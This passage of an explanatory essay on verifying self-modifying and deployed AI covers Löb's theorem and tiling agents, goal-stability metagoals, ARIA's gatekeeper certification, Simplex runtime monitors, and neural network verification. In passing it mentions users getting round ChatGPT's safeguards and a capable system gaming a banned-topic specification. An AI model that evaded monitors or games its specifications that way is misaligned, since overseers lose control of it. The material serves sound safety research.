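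According to MIRI's announcement, the technical methods show that an agent can avoid the obstacle, but "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence are thus only partially addressed".

Others doubted that the obstacle matters for a real machine, which has limited memory. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, points out that, on current physics, the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. He proposes defining AI agents and their surroundings without infinite sets, so that agents can reason in a logic that is both consistent and complete. But a method that settles a question by checking a finite number of cases is little use to an agent that can't check them all. The obstacle also has a finite form, since Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with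 limited resources.

The problem also extends beyond agents that act on proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about itself. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use these logics to model rational agents. The paper offers two replacements that can describe a reflective agent consistently, but they give up some familiar assumptions about what knowing something involves.

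Some critics made the more practical objection that the Löbian obstacle might rarely matter. No general method can decide every question about what programs do, yet engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, because the hard cases rarely come up. This is a fair point about ordinary software, which programmers write to be easy to analyse, but it is weaker for S₁, because S₀ has to vouch for whatever S₁ will decide to do and not just for a piece of code.

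### From proof to probability

An agent that acts only on a proof of success would hardly ever act, because it can rarely be certain how its environment will respond. The laboratory's AI would instead have to compare how likely its options are to succeed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their model to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, and they gave what the announcement calls "a very crude extension" to probabilities and expected utility. How a self-modifying agent should make decisions under uncertainty remained open.

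In 2013, the researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, which offered another way round it. That year, Paul Christiano and others at MIRI worked on a logic in which a system assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. The logic avoids the old contradictions, but no computer could run it.

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), a MIRI report, describes the general task as ensuring that an agent reasons reliably about its future versions, even when they are far more intelligent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the task look even harder. For an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, its future self is another part of the environment, so the agent can't simply assume that its future self will share its goals. If the agent can't specify its goals exactly,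 it will also struggle to guarantee that a successor will help, even one with no ill will.

### What became of the programme

Of the three challenges in its 2014 technical agenda, MIRI thought that designing highly reliable agents offered the most questions that researchers could work on immediately. At the beginning of 2021, its home page still described MIRI as doing "foundational mathematical research". In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it now thought that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. That judgement was about the whole field and the time left, so it doesn't show that tiling is impossible, but it does mean that MIRI no longer expected anyone to have the proof it wanted before launch.

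Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, continued working on the problem. In August 2024 he announced on LessWrong that he was leaving the institute and looking for funding. That November, in *Seeking Collaborators*, he asked others to join his work on tiling, which was unfunded at the time. He later found funding for 2025 and 2026.

### Theorems for agents that weigh chances

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows up Armstrong's observation. In its definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them.

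Much depends on how the agent makes decisions, because some methods give it a reason to rewrite itself. One example is a game in which someone who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, the agent has to decide whether to hand over $10. On tails, it gets $100, but only if it would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories will refuse. If it knew that the game was coming, it would want to turn itself into an agent that pays.

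Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Such an agent pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this formally.

The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, where a policy is a complete table of what to do in every situation. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what the agent outwardly does and not on how it thinks. Every policy that involves self-modification then has the same outward effect as some policy without it, so self-modification can never be strictly better. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already made all its decisions doesn't have to trust a later version of itself. This setup also violates the Vingean principle.

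A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time, but then its choices may not fit together. Suppose you must press a red or a green button, then forget which you pressed and choose again. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If you expect your other self to press red, you will press red too, even though pressing green both times would have paid more. An agent in this trap has a reason to rewrite itself. One of the theorems assumes that such traps don't occur, which Demski and colleagues themselves call a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption.

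Their best theorem comes closer to real trust. The agent knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule, but not what those choices will be. From this it can conclude that modifying itself is never strictly better than leaving itself unchanged. The theorem needs five assumptions, some of them severe. Each modification may change the response to only one situation and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also know how good its future choice will be without knowing which choice it will make. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle again.

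A more basic gap for the laboratory's AI is that the theorems leave out the time an agent spends thinking. An AI that replaces its planning routine with a faster one does so mainly to save that time, so the model omits the reason for the first change in the example. The theorems also show only that the agent doesn't *prefer* to change itself. It may still be indifferent, in which case they give it no reason to resist a change.

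Other researchers are trying to relax the assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned notes without peer review, allows the agent to be somewhat wrong about how good its future choices will be. The agent's preference for any given self-modification can then be no larger than this error. This would protect its goals in the long run only if the error shrinks to zero for all possible modifications at once as the agent learns.

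Demski and colleagues hope to prove a better theorem using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements with limited computing power. Logical induction gives a system sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, which the best theorem needs. But the system's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, so it would be bound by nearly arbitrary judgements. An earlier attempt to combine logical induction with updatelessness produced no tiling theorem, and the paper ends with a conjecture about what might.

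Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. In the follow-up, any action may disrupt the agent's own computation, as a fall might damage a robot's processor, and self-modification is no longer a special kind of action that always works as planned. For 2026, Demski hopes for a theory that can handle an agent whose concepts change. The laboratory's AI would need such a theory when it stops describing the world in its engineers' terms.

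He has also extended the question to people deciding whether to trust AI, since any good reasons an agent has for trusting a smarter one might apply to them too. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile by a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes this as the aim of his work, and an agent's trust in itself as the simpler case to start from. He says it is impossible to prove "absolute safety from no assumptions", and wants a rigorous argument from stated assumptions.

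### Checks that the system cannot rewrite

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) looks at programming languages in which a program can inspect and change itself while it runs. Amin suggests requiring a proof for every such change, so that programmers can still prove facts about the whole system. She thinks advances in verification and large language models have made this more practical. If the proof checker stays fixed, it never has to approve a successor to itself, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't come up. As with Weaver's restriction, the system can then improve every part of itself except the checker.

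*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses statistics instead of proof. The large model at the centre of the system stays frozen, and the agent may modify only a small add-on that steers the model and the software around it. Each modification must pass a gate, which issues a certificate that people can audit and counts the risk of error against a fixed budget. This answers the compounding argument as falling risks do, because the total risk stays bounded however many changes the agent makes. However, the guarantee depends on the limits on self-modification. The gates can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces, so an AI of this kind could never rebuild itself as the laboratory's does.

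### Goals that may move within limits

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who led the work on OpenCog, proposed a design called GOLEM, which chooses its next version by predicting how well each candidate would serve the original goals. Goertzel doesn't think a useful guarantee requires a proof at every step. He argued informally that such a system would be "steadfast", meaning that over a long period it would either keep pursuing its original goals or stop acting. Stopping is a sensible fallback when a system can no longer tell whether it is keeping its goals, but it helps only if the system detects the problem.

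*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) gives a self-modifying system metagoals, which are goals about its own goals. One metagoal strongly biases the system against changing its top-level goals but does not restrict its other changes too much. Another lets the top-level goals change, but only at a moderate pace.

The mathematics comes from the contraction mapping theorem. If a rule always brings any two points closer together by at least some fixed proportion, applying it repeatedly leads toward a single point that the rule does not move, wherever you start. Here the points are versions of the system, and the rule is one round of self-modification. If the metagoal makes each round a contraction, the system will approach a version whose goals no longer change.

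For example, suppose that the first change moves the goals by one unit and that each later change moves them at most nine-tenths as far as the one before. The fiftieth change then moves them by less than 0.006 units, and the total movement stays within ten units however many changes there are. As with the corruption risks that halve at every change, the movements shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

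The theorem guarantees that the goals will settle, but they may settle up to ten units from where they started. Limiting only the size of each change guarantees even less, because a million changes of a thousandth of a unit can move the goals by a thousand units. Goertzel's approach suits people who, like Yudkowsky, don't want to fix today's values forever, but it needs a measure of distance between goals under which small changes are ones people could accept. Deleting one item from a long list of things the AI must never do is a very small edit that could be fatal.

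## The argument for certifying each deployment

No one has found a theorem that would cover the laboratory's AI through all its rewrites. Per-deployment certification does not need one. It follows the way regulators already certify aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices for particular uses. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems capable of similar harm should meet standards at least as strict. They would require developers to show that a system above some level of risk is safe before anyone uses it.

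Supporters of certifying each deployment doubt that testing alone can show that an AI system is safe. Testers spent several months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only on roads like the test roads. The estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

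An evaluation puts a finite list of questions to a model and estimates how often its answers are unsafe. In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple says he would prefer an upper bound on the chance of an unsafe outcome that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family. For the grid controller, that family would include every level of demand and every combination of failures that M allows.

### A setting small enough to describe

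Such a bound requires a specification and a world model, and both are much easier to write for one grid than for the whole world. Engineers already measure frequency, so F fits on one line. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that writing safety specifications is routine in controller design, where engineers prove that robots won't collide or that a drone will stay inside a safe region.

They contrast this with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the specification would need a very detailed world model, and people would still disagree about borderline cases. The engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A rough substitute for "harmful", such as a list of banned topics, may work until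 a capable system starts looking for advice that avoids those topics but still does harm.

A well-chosen setting can also make it possible to certify a system when nobody knows how to specify some of its parts. It is much easier to define formally what it means for a car not to hit anyone than what it means for its camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Similarly, if the grid controller contains a neural network that forecasts demand, the certificate doesn't need to define a good forecast as long as the frequency stays in its band.

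Dalrymple set out criteria for the areas where ARIA might demonstrate its methods first. Scientists should already broadly agree about how the system works and be able to measure it in enough detail. Small differences in starting conditions should not swamp the predictions. The problem should be difficult because “there’s just a lot of moving parts”. He also wanted problems that come in many sizes, from almost trivial to beyond present methods, and existing controllers to compare the new ones with. Balancing an electricity grid was one of his candidates.

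The laboratory's AI doesn't come close to meeting these criteria. Its makers can't list the places where it will act, so they have nothing definite to measure or agree on.

### A period short enough to prove

The deployment can also have an end date. Dalrymple and colleagues propose letting a system run for a fixed period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless someone has successfully verified it again by then. For the grid, the safe mode is the backup controller.

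A daily guarantee lapses by itself, whereas an unlimited one stays in force until somebody finds a fault in it. If the proof search fails one evening, or the engineers can't update M in time, the neural network stops controlling the grid even if nobody has found an error.

A fixed period also gives the verifier less to prove, and it can make a claim true that would be false over a longer period. Suppose M allows demand to exceed the forecast by up to 100 megawatts in any hour, and only the batteries can make up the difference. Over a day they might have to supply an extra 2,400 megawatt-hours, which a large fleet could store. Over a year, the shortfall could reach 876,000 megawatt-hours, which no realistic fleet could cover. The claim that the controller will keep the frequency in its band for a year is then false, so no proof search can succeed. With daily certificates, the operator can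 measure the charge each evening, buy extra power if the batteries are low, and start the next proof from the resulting charge.

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues also falls with every step. If M is wrong with probability ε = 10⁻⁴ at each step, the bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. A controller that issues a command every four seconds takes 1,000 steps in a little over an hour and 21,600 in a day, by which time the bound is about 12%.

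As with the ten years of daily certificates, though, splitting the time into shorter periods doesn't reduce the total risk by itself. The operator gains only if something improves at the renewals, for example if new measurements replace outdated ones or engineers correct the model after its predictions prove inaccurate.

Renewals also have to be cheap, or operators will be tempted to skip them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the cost to be a one-time expense for working out the specifications and building the verification methods, with each further system costing much less to verify. Thorough testing, by contrast, presumably costs as much for each new system as for the one before.

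### From a draft model to a running controller

The first thesis describes a workflow for producing such certificates. Dalrymple calls it the "gatekeeper" approach, after an AI whose job is to understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The grid controller would go through it as follows.

The engineers begin with M, a mathematical model of the grid. AI assistants fine-tuned for the purpose read technical drawings, spreadsheets, scientific papers and past measurements, and propose pieces of the model. Each proposal is a patch, a small change to a shared file in a version control system, which records every change. People audit every patch, and the model has to be in a language they can read because every later step depends on it being true of the grid. Dalrymple limits these assistants to roughly human-level ability, whereas the AI that eventually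 runs the grid might be far more capable than any person.

The specification goes through the same system of patches and reviews. Here the assistants help groups of people to discuss the risks and benefits and to turn their conclusions into numbers. Dalrymple gives a sample specification, which in words requires that

P(someone is harmed with the controller running who would not have been harmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

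Both halves of the comparison use the same weather and the same equipment failures. If a town loses power in a storm, the harm counts against the controller if it happened only because the controller drained the batteries an hour before the storm, but not if the town would have lost power anyway.

The auditors would have several things to check even in this short formula. If it covers a day, a limit of one in ten thousand allows about one harmful event in 27 years, but if it covers an hour, it allows nearly one a year. One injury violates the specification just as a thousand deaths would. The words "done nothing" matter most. If "nothing" means no control at all, the controller could black out the country without violating the specification, because a grid that nobody balances soon fails and nearly everyone would have lost power anyway. The comparison must be with how operators run the grid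 today.

Once F and M are ready, a process similar to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, trains a general AI model into a controller that is easier to verify. Another AI, the verifier, searches for a proof that the controller meets F in M. If it finds conditions under which the controller fails, such as the loss of two power stations on a windless evening, the engineers can add them to the training data. When the search succeeds, the verifier produces a certificate, which a formally verified proof checker then reviews.

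Dalrymple leaves the go/no-go decision on every new deployment to people, even when the certificate is valid. They weigh the certified risk against the expected benefits. For version 3.2 of the controller, the operators could look at the certificate, its assumptions and some simulated runs and still refuse to deploy it, perhaps because they know of a new undersea cable that M leaves out. The grid's engineers also have to make sure that the program they install computes the same function as the network in the proof, and the thesis lists a tool for this only as a stretch goal. After launch, the monitor compares incoming data with M.

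### A check before every command

The period can be much shorter than a day. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, reduce it to a single command. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls something physical.)

Their design is a variant of the older Simplex architecture, in which an unverified but capable main controller shares a machine with a backup controller that engineers have proved safe. A trusted program, the decision module, switches to the backup if the main controller is about to cause trouble. For complicated machines, proving the backup safe can be as hard as the original problem. In the black-box version, neither controller needs a proof, because the decision module checks their output while the machine is running. At each step:

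1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller drafts a plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and is supposed to end somewhere safe.
3. The decision module uses a model of the machine to work out where the plan could lead under every disturbance the model allows. If the plan is permanently safe, the module stores it in place of the old plan.
4. If the plan isn't safe, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
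5. The module carries out the first command of the plan it holds and removes that command from the plan, unless it is the only one left.

A plan is permanently safe if the machine stays within its limits while the plan runs, and forever afterwards if the last command is repeated. The proof that the machine never leaves its limits is an induction, like the one for the thermostat. The module starts with a permanently safe plan. At each step it either keeps that plan or replaces it with another that the check has shown to be permanently safe. Once the first command is carried out, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new position, so the module has a permanently safe plan at every step, whatever the two controllers do.

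Mehmood and colleagues tried this on simulated F-16 fighter jets that had to cross a circle without colliding. When neural networks steered the jets directly, two jets collided. With the decision module in place, 15 jets crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, although the networks still sometimes issued unsafe commands.

The safety theorem would also hold for a module that rejected every new plan and never let the main controller act. A second theorem guarantees that the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup controller always finds one, and the module always recognises it as safe.

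The grid is a harder case than a car or a drone, which can pull over or land and stay there indefinitely. Demand keeps changing and batteries run down, so repeating one fixed command won't keep the grid safe forever. Engineers would need either to steer it to a state where a simple feedback controller can hold it steady, an option Mehmood and colleagues suggest, or to accept plans that last only until human operators can step in.

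Dalrymple's thesis includes a looser form of the architecture, in which the verifier must certify before each action that the backup is still "very likely" able to recover. Because "very likely" allows a small risk at each check, the risks add up again. At 21,600 commands a day, keeping the daily risk within one in a million means each check can allow a risk of only about one in twenty billion.

### A guarantee without an end date

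The simplex theorem has no final time step, and the wider framework described by Dalrymple and colleagues also allows a system to be deployed with an infinite time horizon. They rank the options for a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The top option uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Their scale for specifications ends with one that covers everything humans might want in all contexts.

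Combining these options gives a statement of the pre-launch guarantee, as long as S covers every successor. The two plans can therefore use the same mathematical language, and the case for finite certificates is mainly that people have some chance of obtaining them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might achieve the top level of world modelling for a system's sensors but not for its dealings with society.

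### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think it will fail because of the world model. Proofs are about symbols, and the critics see no way to get from them to strong guarantees about physical events. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out bugs in part of the landing system for the Mars rover Perseverance. They proved nothing about the landing itself, which a short circuit could still have ruined.

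The objection is strongest for the dangers that worry people most. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and approves only sequences whose risk of harmful use is below a set limit. That system would need a model of how molecules cause disease. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start a simulation of the body would also be missing. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the brain, took up 1.4 petabytes.

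The critics conclude that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. The grid controller's certificate is close to that kind of guarantee, so on this point the critics and the supporters of per-deployment certification disagree less than it seems. They still disagree about how far the method extends beyond cases like the grid.

Defenders reply that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever system they are given. They add that physicists have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that each branch of engineering has well-tested models based on those laws. The argument from physics is stronger for power lines than for diseases, because nobody can work out the present state of a patient's cells from the laws of physics alone.

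Sometimes a narrower claim is enough. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens requires a list of sequences but no simulation of the human body, and Dalrymple and colleagues count it among the easy early targets. But a list of known pathogens doesn't protect against new ones, which people fear an AI might design.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the claim that the world is too complex. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. This keeps the certificate accurate but doesn't make it useful, because with enough uncertainty the verifier can guarantee almost nothing.

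They also argue that in the most feared scenarios, an AI reliably carries out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for that, it should be possible to model it accurately. But an attacker needs to predict only one route to its goal, while a safety model has to cover all of them. An AI's ability to predict events also doesn't give people a model they can read and audit.

Their last answer is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. The million-mile test of the self-driving car, for instance, relies on the unstated assumption that other drivers won't change. This is their best reply because it shows that critics can't avoid the problem by choosing a different method. It doesn't show that a proof from doubtful assumptions is worth more than extensive testing in the real setting.

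Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants a portfolio of methods because the field is so new, but he thinks that many papers "substantially over-claim". Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a portfolio, but their examples include a medical adviser that would need a model of the human body and an agent that would stabilise the Earth's climate, so the charge of over-claiming has some basis.

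### What ARIA changed

ARIA backed its programme with £59 million, and the first thesis had a broader goal than safer grids. Dalrymple hoped that developers around the world would agree to use their most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until defences against rogue AI were ready. He wanted those defences ready in less than 15 years. He modelled the developers' choice as a game between two players. The numbers are one player's expected payoffs, on a scale where 1 means winning the race with an unrestricted AI that causes no accident.

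| | The other player accepts the restriction | The other player doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the restriction | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Don't accept it | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Accepting is the better choice only if the other player also accepts, because accepting alone is the worst outcome. Both players would do best to accept together, so the plan depended on broad agreement. The figures assume that the chance of a catastrophic accident is 50% with unrestricted AI and 0.6% with restricted AI, and that for ten years restricted AI earns about 17% of what unrestricted AI would. Dalrymple chose the 50% as the least confident guess between two possible outcomes, not as an estimate from evidence. If the figure were low enough, each player would do better to refuse, regardless of what the other did.

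By May 2026, ARIA no longer expected such an agreement in time. Nora Ammann, by then the programme director, writes that international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

The other reason for the revision was the speed of AI progress. The original plan included a large project to fine-tune AI models for writing world models, searching for proofs and training controllers. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the project was meant to develop would soon appear without it, and that he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. ARIA cancelled the project and moved its £18 million into tools that help people and AI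 systems write models and specifications and check proofs.

ARIA also changed what it wants to verify first, and its initial focus is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in the interview was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires and now often use the internet, where AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. He chose cybersecurity because results come faster there and he expected AI to change society sooner than he had previously thought.

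Ammann still includes the certified combination of main controller, monitor and backup for physical systems, but only once the tools have matured. She leaves open how much AI can help with this work, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are, and on whether they stay steerable through 2030.

Neither she nor Dalrymple presents the move to software as a concession to the critics of world models. But the critics' objection has less force there, because engineers can define exactly which messages a firewall may let through without predicting the weather or the demand for electricity.

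## How a changed system is verified again

Suppose the engineers finish version 3.3 of the grid controller while version 3.2 is running. They can keep running 3.2 under its own certificate until the verifier has finished with 3.3. But the grid itself can also change without warning. If a storm takes out a major line for a month, the certificate for 3.2 may no longer apply, in which case the backup controller has to take over until the operator has a new certificate. If each proof takes a week, improvements to the controller arrive a week late, and the controller is also out of service for a week whenever an unexpected change in the grid invalidates its certificate.

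### Proving everything afresh

The simplest option is to discard the old proof and run the verifier on the new version. Researchers compare verifiers for neural networks in a yearly competition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with seven ranked tools. Each problem consists of a network, a range for every input and a condition on the outputs. The tool has to prove that the condition always holds within those ranges or find an input that breaks it. In a typical problem, the tool checks whether slight changes to the pixels of a correctly labelled picture can change the network's label.

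Much of the difficulty comes from a common kind of neuron that passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The leading tools first calculate limits on each neuron's input. If the limits show that the input is always positive or never positive, the neuron is easy to handle. Otherwise, the tool can split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and calculate tighter limits for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved the condition in every case or found a counterexample. Researchers call this method branch and bound. In the worst case, every undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so 20 give about a million cases and 40 give about a trillion.

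How large a network a tool can handle therefore depends heavily on the question. The benchmarks include ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each; image classifiers with millions of parameters (numbers, mostly weights, that are adjusted in training); and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But some of the questions about VGG-16 let only a single pixel change, and fewer than half of the teams voted to put it in the regular contest. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one tool proved many properties of a small vision transformer in about a second each, while most of the competing tools recorded no result for it.

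Large language models are transformers too, but they have billions of parameters. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call full verification of general-purpose models technically remote, and add that for many open-ended tasks it is hard even to specify what the model should do.

The grid controller could be a much smaller network, but it needs a harder kind of proof than a picture classifier, because its commands change the grid and the grid's response becomes its next input. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, can handle such loops, for example when a network has to keep a car at a safe distance for a set time. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool of 2025, can verify learned Lyapunov functions, the kind of certificate Ammann hopes for on power grids. A new technique can cut the time this takes by more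 than half.

A fresh proof can take little computing. Each tool in the competition ran on a single rented machine, with at most six hours for all the questions in a benchmark. Trusting the result is harder. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually didn't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted the claim that a property held unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. An operator who wants a certificate in Dalrymple's sense also needs a proof that a simple program can check.

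### Reusing the old proof

Programmers revising ordinary software often change only a small part of it, so many proofs about the rest still apply. Retraining a neural network usually shifts weights across one or many layers. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) gives this as the reason engineers can't simply re-verify networks with the methods they use for programs. The paper's own method, an example of incremental verification or proof transfer, reuses the verifier's earlier search for a proof but not the conclusions of that search.

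The method starts from the tree of cases that proved the old network correct. It keeps the splits that contributed most to that proof and checks the resulting cases with the new weights. If the verifier can't prove a case, it splits that case further. The result is as reliable as a fresh proof, because the "on" and "off" cases cover every possibility whatever the weights are, and the verifier proves each case again.

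On the networks tested, this was 43 times as fast as starting from scratch in the best case and 2.4 times as fast on average (the geometric mean). At the average rate, a proof that used to take ten hours takes a little over four, which helps an operator who retrains the controller every night. The speed-up doesn't make much larger networks verifiable, because where each undecided neuron doubles the work, a speed-up of 2.4 allows only one more neuron in the same time, and a speed-up of 43 allows only five.

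A verifier can also reuse an earlier search when the network stays the same and only the question changes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that finds which parts of an input determine a network's answer by checking a long series of questions about the network. Each question usually differs from the previous one by a single input feature, so the verifier starts from the cases where the last search ended. An operator who slightly narrows the permitted frequency band might save time in the same way.

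A verifier can also reuse conclusions from earlier searches. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a component that records combinations of cases the verifier has ruled out, so later searches can skip them. This is sound only if the reasons for ruling them out still apply. They may not apply after retraining, because the new weights may allow a combination that the old ones made impossible.

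*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes two shortcuts for updated networks. If only the last layer has changed, the verifier can reuse its results for all the earlier layers. The other shortcut is to replace each weight with a range and verify the network for all values in those ranges at once. The old result then holds as long as retraining leaves each weight inside its range. But the ranges must be narrow enough for the proof to succeed, and ordinary retraining does nothing to keep the weights inside them.

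### A region of safe updates

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) make the ranges as wide as they can and then force every update to stay inside them. They want to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses the ability to do an old one. Similarly, further training can weaken a language model's safeguards even if the users mean no harm.

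The goal is an update procedure that keeps the expected error on the earlier task at or below a limit δ for any new training data, even data chosen by an attacker. A procedure that never changes the model meets this goal, so the practical question is how much change the limit allows.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe this room as a locally invariant domain, a connected region in parameter space that contains the current weights and meets the error limit at every point. Each point is one complete setting of the network's weights. Finding the largest such domain is intractable if it can have any shape, so they use simpler shapes, mainly boxes, which have a lower and an upper limit for each weight.

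The method checks a box by looking for the worst case. Take a classifier that outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. It gives the test example x = (2, 1), for which "yes" is the right answer, a score of 1. Suppose the box lets w₁ range from 0.8 to 1.3 and w₂ from −1.2 to −0.7. The lowest score any weights in the box can give this example is 0.8 × 2 − 1.2 × 1 = 0.4. That is still positive, so every classifier in the box gets the example right. If the lowest score were negative, the method would count the example as an error. When 95 of 100 examples pass, every classifier in the box is at least 95% accurate on those 100.

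For a deeper network, the program carries the ranges through layer by layer, which takes at most about four times the computation of running the network normally. To find a large box, it alternates between widening the box and adjusting a penalty, which grows while the worst-case error is above δ. The search needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so it uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, but the final certificate uses the real accuracy.

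The largest box was not the most useful, because as the search went on, the box grew mainly along weights that hardly affect the output and left almost no room for the weights that mattered for the next task. The program therefore saves several boxes during the search and chooses among them later.

If training on new data moves the two weights to (1.5, −0.9), the method resets the first to 1.3, the nearest value in the box, and leaves the second alone. In a long training run, this projection happens after every step. When the network learns several tasks in turn, the program calculates a box for each task and keeps the weights in the overlap of all the boxes. The overlap can only shrink as tasks are added, but engineers who have kept some of the old data can instead calculate a new box around the current weights.

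With this method, S in the certificate covers every version whose weights lie in the box, rather than a single version. As with a pre-launch proof, the engineers finish the proof before anyone has seen the later versions. The method would not cover the laboratory's AI, which replaces its planning routine and its memory, because the box applies to only one network design.

#### What the experiments found

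In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits in five pairs, one pair after another. When it had to tell apart all the digits seen so far, its accuracy over 100 runs was competitive with that of established methods for reducing forgetting, and the network also had a guaranteed minimum accuracy. An earlier method with guarantees tended to produce ranges so narrow that the network could hardly learn.

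The guarantee limits how much the network can learn. In a separate test on the first two pairs, the network averaged only 20% accuracy on the second pair when confined to an ordinary box. Accuracy rose to 73% when the program used some data from the second pair to decide which weights needed room to change, and froze the other 82.5% of the weights. Without that data, the best average was 39%. The method therefore works much better for planned updates, such as adding a language to a product, than for responses to unexpected events.

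Learning two pairs of digits took about 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. Calculating the box took about 13 of the 43 seconds.

For larger models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues let only the classifier at the end change. In a test with photographs, they trained a standard image network on one task and then froze everything except the classifier. They also used frozen language models from several companies, including OpenAI and Alibaba, to turn text into lists of numbers, and trained a single layer on top to detect hate speech. After updates on five other hate-speech datasets, the models sometimes did slightly worse on the new data than an unrestricted baseline and sometimes did as well or better. The guaranteed accuracy on the original data was lower than the accuracy the models actually kept, but high enough to be useful. Results were similar when a classifier for English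 reviews learned other languages.

They limited the changes to the end of the network because the ranges grow with depth. If each neuron in a chain multiplies its input by a weight between 0.95 and 1.05, the result after ten layers can be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.63 times the original input. After a hundred layers, the range is 0.006 to 131 times. To keep the worst case acceptable in a deep network, the method has to allow almost no change to the early layers, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that these layers may become effectively frozen.

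#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers average performance on the earlier task, not performance on the new task or on any particular kind of case. A model that keeps its 95% accuracy may now fail on every example of a rare type that makes up 3% of the data. The definition can also apply to other properties, including alignment if someone can measure it, but all the experiments measure accuracy.

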